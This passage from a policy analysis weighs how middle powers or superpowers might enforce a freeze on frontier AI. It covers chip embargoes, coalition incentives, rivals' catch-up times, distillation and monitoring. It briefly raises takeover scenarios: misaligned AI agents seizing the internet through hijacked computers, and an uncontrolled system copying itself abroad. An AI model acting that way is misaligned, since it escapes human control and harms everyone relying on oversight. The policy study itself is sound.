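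That figure is too optimistic, because the four do not have equal power. The American company Micron also makes advanced memory, and chip factories that already have ASML's machines could keep using them for some time without new ones. Only Taiwan could cut off most of Nvidia's supply at once. The United States could retaliate by withholding the American parts and software that the four need.

An embargo would slow American developers compared with their present plans, but it would not stop their models from improving, because American companies would still have the millions of AI chips they already own. MIRI points out that a country under embargo would gradually lose computing power as its chips wore out and became obsolete, but better algorithms could more than make up for that loss. Suppose that each year the American stock shrank by a fifth and better algorithms continued to cut the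 compute needed for a given capability to a third. After one year the remaining chips could do the work of 0.8 × 3, or 2.4, times the original stock, and after three years almost 14 times.

China would be harder to pressure this way, because it already has to manage without the best chipmaking machines. The coalition could stop servicing China's older machines and shut Chinese goods out of its markets, but China could respond by cutting off exports of rare earths.

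An embargo on both superpowers would hurt American AI more than Chinese AI, at least at first, because cutting Nvidia's output would remove much of the American advantage in computing power. Officials in Washington would probably see the coalition as helping China, whatever its members intended. The MIRI draft avoids this problem because the United States and China would lead the agreement together.

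### What the United States could do in return

The countries with the most leverage over American AI also depend heavily on American protection. Taiwan needs American weapons and hopes for American help if China attacks. Japan and South Korea host American troops and rely on the American nuclear umbrella, which also covers the Netherlands through NATO. The United States used such dependence to stop the South Korean and Taiwanese bomb programmes, and could do so again to protect its supply of chips. Before cutting off chips, a Taiwanese president would have to decide whether superintelligence was a more urgent danger than a Chinese invasion.

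Middle powers also depend on the United States for AI itself. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment describe an example in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026). In 2026 Anthropic offered its most advanced model, Mythos, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered it to end all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. Washington later lifted the order. The episode gave other countries a reason to want more leverage, but it also showed how quickly they could lose tools that their companies and security services were starting to use.

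The US government is already trying to organise many of the countries the coalition would need. About two dozen countries, including Japan, South Korea and Australia, have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of AI models, chips and minerals. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Pax Silica* that a draft State Department letter tells 35 countries they cannot belong to both this group and China's rival one. Kazakhstan had joined both. Pax Silica is not binding, but if a country can annoy Washington by signing a Chinese declaration, it can expect a much stronger reaction if it joins an embargo on American AI.

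China punishes disobedience too. Taipei Times (2026) calls it a "dependency superpower", whose influence comes from making other countries rely on its exports. The commentary endorses a speech at Davos in January 2026 by the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, who said that countries caught between the great powers could either compete for their favour or combine. Carney was talking about world politics in general, and many governments that favour combining to protect their trade would not want to do so to stop AI.

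Complete economic isolation would also hurt the coalition's members. Many of their banks, hospitals and ministries run on American software and cloud services, which the United States could restrict in return. A country cannot replace these in a few months. The coalition would be asking voters to accept a serious recession to prevent a danger that their most powerful ally says is under control.

### Who would go first?

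Even if all middle powers wanted a freeze, each would prefer to leave the burden of enforcing it to the others. Suppose ten countries each value a freeze at 100. One of them makes a vital part for AI chips, and by joining the embargo it would raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points. That is worth 10 to the country on average, but it would lose 15 to retaliation, so it stays out, even though the higher chance of a freeze would be worth 100 to the ten countries together. These numbers are invented, but any country with a chokepoint would face this kind of choice.

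The other nine could solve the problem by paying it more than 5. They gain 90 between them, so they can afford to, but each would rather let the others pay. The United States could also offer the country a reward worth 20 for staying out, perhaps tariff cuts and guaranteed access to the best models. The other nine would then have to pay more than 25. They could still afford that, but they would have to raise the money while the United States bargained with each of them separately.

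Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, considers this objection fatal. He praises the paper for being honest about what stopping the superpowers would take, but calls the plan "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" that greatly rewards any member who defects. He also thinks the plan damages the people who promote it, because middle-power governments would see them as wanting to sacrifice the national interest for a global cause, and Americans would see them as foreigners trying to regulate the US economy without asking.

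One of the proposal's authors accepts that the United States could pressure members separately, and suggests very heavy penalties for leaving. But such penalties might discourage countries from joining. The author also says that governments would have to be deeply convinced of the danger. It would be hard to bribe leaders who thought that even the best outcome of the race would leave their country under permanent American control. Few governments seem to think so now. According to Chatham House, anxiety about losing access to frontier technology has made middle powers less willing to regulate it strictly.

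Sharing the burden could also weaken members' commitment. Kaufmann and Pape argue that when countries act together on a moral cause, each starts to ask whether it is bearing more than its share. Acting alone may have helped Britain persist in its campaign against the slave trade, because giving up would have been a national humiliation. In a coalition of twenty governments, each parliament would compare its country's losses with the others' every year, and Taiwan or the Netherlands could show that it was losing more than most.

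Middle powers might find a more selfish argument for a freeze easier to accept. Winter-Levy and the two Carnegie colleagues call the gap between the best AI systems and cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". When this gap is large and growing, countries without frontier developers are at the mercy of those that have them. A freeze would stop the best models from improving, so cheaper ones could catch up. Middle powers would lose the benefits of future models but would no longer fall further behind.

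They would have to give up other uses of their leverage, though. A country that used its chokepoint to stop American AI could hardly also use it to bargain for access to that AI. The Carnegie analysts recommend finding a position in the supply chain because it could make the United States reluctant to cut a country off. Forethought, a research organisation, likewise advises middle powers to secure access to frontier AI and to build up the factories, robots and chipmaking that powerful AI would need. It also suggests placing American data centres where they would be easy to attack, so that the United States would find it harder to break a promise to share.

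Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have leverage. He thinks using it would be "economically suicidal", but that they might do it anyway if AI had damaged them so badly that they saw no other choice. Amadori and colleagues want members to act early, while economic pressure might still be enough. Leicht's reasoning suggests that governments would be willing to act only much later, when a superpower close to superintelligence might accept any temporary loss.

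### Writing rules for others to enforce

Muhammad Amir argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) that middle powers should stop trying to enforce a pause and write rules instead. Rivals can find it awkward to propose limits to each other, because the one who asks may look weak. A neutral country can draft the limits and invite both to accept them. Amir recommends starting with rules that benefit a country even if its rivals ignore them, such as keeping a human in charge of any decision to kill and setting up crisis lines between governments.

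Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons fits this description, since he believed the United States was better off without them whatever anyone else did. A freeze fits it only for a government that thinks superintelligence would probably be a disaster in its own hands. Any other government would want to know that its rivals had stopped too, and Amir does not think those rivals could prove it.

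Middle powers have written rules without the great powers before. Canada and Norway led the campaign for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which more than 160 countries joined. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out, and nobody could make them join. The treaty still stigmatized landmines and greatly reduced the trade in them. But after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, five European members that border Russia decided they needed mines again and left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

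The country that drafts a rule may also lose control of it. In 1969, Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons that included a procedure for the UN to investigate their alleged use. The United States and the Soviet Union later agreed on their own text, which left out that procedure. If middle powers drafted an AI freeze, today's two superpowers could likewise remove the inspections and keep the parts that restrict them least.

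Drafting an agreement in advance could still be useful if the politics changed suddenly. Chatham House expects that lasting rules for AI may come only after a crisis has made inaction worse for states than cooperation. In the weeks after a serious accident, the United States and China might want an agreement faster than their own officials could write one. They would be more likely to include inspections if middle powers had already worked out the details, trained inspectors and tested the methods in their own data centres.

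## How much does the freeze depend on the enforcers' technological lead?

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for a slowdown but set a limit on it. In a passage quoted by Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies were ahead of those in authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slowed by more, he expected projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead and endanger American security. David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected that any slowdown just helps adversaries catch up.

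Amodei had in mind companies that slow down but keep training better models. If the enforcers stopped completely, they would lose their lead sooner. But his limit assumes that China stays outside the agreement and keeps advancing as fast as before. People who dispute the limit mostly dispute China's speed, arguing that Chinese developers advance partly by copying American ones and would slow down without anything new to copy.

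The enforcers may also be ahead in AI models, chips, chipmaking, and the means to find and stop a forbidden project. A freeze lets others catch up in models, but the enforcers can keep much of their lead in the other areas.

### How fast a rival catches up

Suppose the enforcers stop and a rival outside the freeze does not. Let a be the enforcers' lead in months, meaning the time the rival would have needed to reach their best models at its former speed. Let s be the rival's new speed as a fraction of its former speed. It reaches the frozen frontier after a/s months. If AI becomes dangerous m months of progress beyond that frontier, the rival gets there after

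(a + m)/s

With a lead of 8 months and a danger point 12 months further on, the times are:

| Rival's speed after the enforcers stop | Months to the frozen frontier | Months to the danger point |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 | 20 |
| Half | 16 | 40 |
| A tenth | 80 | 200 |

If the enforcers slow to a fraction v of their former speed instead of stopping, the rival catches up after a/(s − v) months. At half speed, enforcers with an 8-month lead would stay ahead for 16 months against a rival at full speed, and for 40 months against a rival at 0.7 of its former speed. If the rival also slowed to half speed, it would never catch up. Amodei's limit is the case where s equals 1. An 8-month lead then allows an 8-month halt or 16 months at half speed, and the enforcers give up 8 months of progress either way.

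Nobody knows m, the number of months between the frontier and the danger point. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. If that is the danger point and it is only 6 months away, a rival working at full speed would reach it in 14 months rather than 20.

The sum a + m is the rival's distance from danger, so the enforcers cannot increase it by moving further ahead before they stop. If they build for another six months, a grows by at most six months and m shrinks by six. If the rival keeps pace, a stays the same and the time left falls from 20 months to 14. A lead in models temporarily gives the enforcers better tools than the rival has. To get more time before the danger point, they have to stop sooner or slow the rival down.

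The enforcers also need time to detect a project, decide what to do and act. Suppose detection takes 12 months, the decision 3 and the action 2, for a total of 17. An outsider that began 8 months behind and worked at full speed would reach the danger point in 20 months, so the enforcers would have 3 months to spare. A member that broke the freeze from the frontier would get there in 12 months at full speed, and the enforcers would be 5 months late. The lead therefore does not protect against the member that holds it, which today would be the United States.

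Whether China joined the freeze would matter more than the size of the American lead. If both countries stopped, the next closest developer would be a couple of years behind, Scher and colleagues estimate. Even at full speed, a country 24 months behind would need 36 months to reach the danger point.

### The American lead in models

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models agree fairly well when analysts measure it in months. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the gap at about four to eight months. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it might reach nine months.

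Test scores are much harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's annual survey found the best Chinese model only 2.7 percent behind. In October, the state-owned China Daily put the gap at about 3 percent and called it the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Yet Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that by 8 December no Chinese model was in the top ten of a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind the leader, compared with a gap of 4 points in January.

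Part of that increase comes from a change in the test, which now gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that a model does on its own. But new releases also widened the gap from 12 points to 18 in just over a month, as the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1.

A lead in points is also hard to convert into months. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. In early 2026, models with published weights, many of them Chinese, trailed the best score by an average of 8 points, or about seven months at that rate. But Epoch AI measured their lag at four months, presumably because the best score was rising faster than its trend at the time.

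For an enforcer, the gap in cyberattack ability may matter more than the gap in general ability. In July the American and British governments tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One of the tests in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models.

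That lead may have amounted to only a few months, even though it looks huge. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, performs about as well on three new simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July, AISI estimated that models with published weights were four to seven months behind in cyberattacks, and it thinks the gap has broadly held since.

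Anyone can download the weights of K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published in November and can no longer recall. A country with no AI industry could build on that model and start only months behind the frontier, although it would still lack chips and experienced engineers. The couple of years that Scher and colleagues allow for third countries may therefore be too long.

### When there is nothing new to copy

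The essay *America First* argues that a halt by the leader also slows its followers. If Chinese companies build their models largely by imitating public American ones, then slowing the American models might slow progress everywhere, without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and recommends that researchers measure how much of each foreign model derives from American ones.

Distillation is the most disputed kind of imitation. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model on them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this to American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping them, but it also cites two Chinese sources. An article in a Chinese state-owned outlet called distillation a "back door" on which the country's AI companies depend, and a former ByteDance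 researcher said that companies use it to avoid producing their own data.

Followers learn from the leader in other ways too. They can read about a method that works and skip the leader's failed experiments. Even when the leader keeps a method secret, they can see from its success that the goal is within reach, which makes an expensive attempt easier to justify. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, add smuggled chips, purchased training tasks, espionage, returning employees and the help researchers get from using American models. They argue that anyone planning a slowdown should ask how large the gap would become if the United States slowed, not how large it is now.

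AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted, China would need about a year to catch up. It puts the present US lead at four to eight months, which implies that China would advance at between a third and two thirds of its former speed. If the danger point were 12 months of progress at the former speed past the frontier, China would reach it 30 to 48 months after the halt.

A different calculation gives a similar speed. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. A Chinese company that learned nothing from the leader would make about 0.53 months of progress for each month of American progress, so the gap would grow by about 17 months in three years. The actual gap has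 averaged only seven months since 2023. Copying probably explains much of the difference, although the compute ratio has changed over time and Chinese companies may also use their chips better.

The slowdown may be smaller than this for two reasons. *America First* acknowledges that Chinese companies invented several techniques that American companies now use, so they are capable of original work. Existing American models would also stay in use under a freeze, and Chinese developers could keep distilling them. The rival might therefore approach the frozen frontier quickly and slow down only after reaching it. If it made the first 8 months' worth of progress at 0.8 of its former speed and the next 12 months' worth at 0.3, it would catch up after 10 months but need another 40 to reach the danger point. The freeze could then appear to be failing in its first year while the rival was still more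 than three years from that point.

Theft could close the gap much faster. Parrack argues that the American lead is partly an illusion, because a government that steals a model's weights gains most of that lead overnight, and AI companies are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. AI Futures Project thinks companies might even end up further ahead if they slowed down while rapidly improving their security. The same would be true in a freeze, because the models worth stealing would stop improving and guards could concentrate on a fixed set of them.

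### Leads that last longer

| Lead | Size today | What happens under a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | About four to nine months over China | Disappears if China keeps building |
| Chips in use | About nine to one over China, by Parrack's estimate | Lasts for years, but shrinks if members stop making chips and China does not |
| Chipmaking | Several years in the most advanced machines | Lasts while members maintain their factories and control exports |
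| Detection and force | Large over most countries, uncertain over great powers | Mostly unaffected, except where it depends on AI |

Parrack argues that compute is the real American advantage over China because it would take years to lose. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly suggests that the United States preserve its compute advantage, protect its technical secrets and compete hard in AI applications.

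But Parrack defends a slowdown in which American companies continue some frontier research. They could match China's research with a small part of their compute, spend the rest on safety and on running AI, and speed up again if China came too close. A non-building enforcer could not use its chips for that frontier research, but it could still run far more copies of permitted AI. If the United States has nine units of compute to China's one, and China uses half of its unit for research, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China for running AI after matching that research. If it did no frontier research, the ratio would be 18.

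Chip controls can also slow the rival, but its research speed would fall by less than its compute. By Parrack's estimate, 3.5 times the compute gives 1.9 times the research speed, so speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. If that held more widely, halving a rival's compute would reduce its speed to about 0.7 of what it was, and the 20 months in the earlier example would become 28 or 29. The enforcers would have to remove about three quarters of the rival's compute to halve its speed, and leave it with about one chip in ninety to cut its speed to a tenth. These figures extrapolate far from a single rough estimate, but they suggest that chip controls would have to work alongside limits on research and distillation.

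These methods overlap somewhat. Anthropic points out that developers need compute to distil a model and to test new algorithms, so a shortage of chips slows both.

The chip lead over China is still growing. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027, down from 4 percent in 2026. If a freeze capped chip production by its members while China stayed outside, the lead would start to shrink. The members would have to choose between limiting the number of chips that one of them could misuse and keeping their advantage over China.

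Chipmaking is probably the safest lead to rely on, because a country that has fallen behind needs new machines, suppliers and trained staff to catch up. Factories can maintain the lead by making chips for permitted AI, phones and cars. The MIRI draft would stop members from designing better AI chips, so an outsider could eventually match their designs, but it would still have to learn to mass-produce them.

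### A fixed threshold allows more each year

Better algorithms help a rival outside the freeze, and they also weaken the compute limit inside it.

Parshall compares today's gain in efficiency, about three times a year, with a gain of 1.5 times a year under a treaty like MIRI's. The lower rate is an assumption by another researcher, Robi Rahman, about how well the restrictions on research would work. This is how many times more useful a fixed amount of compute becomes:

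| Years since the freeze began | Gains of 1.5 times a year | Gains of 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 27 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 243 |
| 10 | 58 | 59,000 |

The enforcers could compensate by lowering the threshold. After three years at the higher rate, they would have to cut the MIRI draft's limit from 10^24 FLOP to about 3.7 × 10^22. On the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s could perform that much computation in less than four weeks, so inspectors would have to search for clusters too small to require registration.

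The ban on research slows this erosion, but it has an awkward side effect. Parshall's two-year window for finding a secret project comes from a formula for the longest training run worth starting:

T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance for its price, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At today's rates they add up to about 2.7, which gives 4.5 months. Under a treaty they might add up to 0.49, which gives about two years. Slower progress keeps the threshold meaningful for longer, but it also makes it worthwhile for a secret project to run a few hidden chips for two years.

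### Frozen models that do research

The catch-up arithmetic treats s as fixed, but a rival could speed up by using existing AI for research. Amodei wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models increasingly help build their successors. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's R&D led by its Claude models has risen from under 1 percent to 26 percent. At OpenAI, the average researcher's AI agents now do 5.7 days' work each day, up from half a day's.

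A freeze stops these models from improving, but they keep whatever research ability they already have. If they raised a rival's speed from 0.5 to 0.8, the rival would reach the danger point in the earlier example in 25 months instead of 40. A rival with many chips could exceed its former speed. AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave a lot of compute outside frontier research, and that AI might then advance very fast if the agreement collapsed. If a member at the frontier broke the agreement and advanced at twice the former speed, it would take six months to reach a danger point that was 12 months away at the former speed.

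AI Futures Project proposes that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This would help in a slowdown, when new models keep appearing. Under a freeze it would make no difference after nine months, because every model would be old enough. The group also mentions a limit based on a model's capability, which would continue to work. Auditors would have to judge whether people were using a model for AI research, and AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this with some practice.

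But no auditor could check a downloaded model running on hidden chips. A freeze that began before models could do much research on their own would have avoided this problem, and each new release of a strong model's weights makes it worse.

### Enforcing with older AI

Monitoring is the part of enforcement that least needs frontier AI. AI can help sort satellite images and review training code, but models permitted under the freeze should be good enough for most of this. A defector with better AI might disguise its code or forge its records more convincingly, so inspectors would want physical evidence that did not depend on anyone's software.

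Defending computer networks is harder. Anthropic reports that after getting access to its Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. A freeze would give defenders everywhere time to find and fix the flaws that permitted models can discover, while law-abiding developers built no stronger models for attackers to use. Defenders would still be exposed to flaws that only a stronger model could find.

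More copies of a weaker model might make up for some of the difference. Parrack suggests that with nine times as much AI, the United States could put several AI defenders against each Chinese attacker. If each copy had a 32.2 percent chance of solving a problem, to borrow Kimi K3's score, and nine copies tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.678⁹, or about 97 percent. But copies of the same model tend to fail at the same things, so even a thousand copies may not solve a problem that is beyond the model's ability. AISI found that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor the Anthropic model could complete its hardest simulated network.

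Outdated AI would hamper sabotage most, because a better model might be defending the data centre. Sanctions, chip seizures and missile strikes depend much less on AI. An enforcer that doesn't build frontier AI would therefore lose some of its covert options first and might have to choose sooner between economic pressure and open force. It could keep a stronger model in storage for such an emergency, but that would risk theft and suspicion.

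### Could a defector become too strong to stop?

Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series, argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons. If so, no threat could work against a defector that already had superintelligence.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that a small lead in models would turn into military domination. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks why manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics would no longer count. A defector with an excellent model would still need time to build factories that could turn its designs into weapons. Meanwhile, it would still need foreign goods, and the enforcers could still bomb it. It might become safe from sabotage within months, but from sanctions or bombing only after years, unless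 its AI could disable the enforcers' command systems or it already had nuclear weapons.

Bauschard also asks why anyone should expect the United States to control an AI powerful enough to make all those other strengths irrelevant. The same doubt applies to a defector. A government that lost control of its AI would be no stronger than before, but the enforcers would still have failed, because the system could copy itself to computers in other countries. Having more aircraft than the defector would do little to stop this once training had finished.

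The enforcers would be safest if they stopped a project while their own models were still better, which gives them a/s months rather than (a + m)/s. For an outsider 8 months behind, that is 8 months if it advances at full speed or 16 at half speed. The enforcers have no such period against a member that starts at the ceiling, because its first successful forbidden run could produce a better model than any they are allowed to use.
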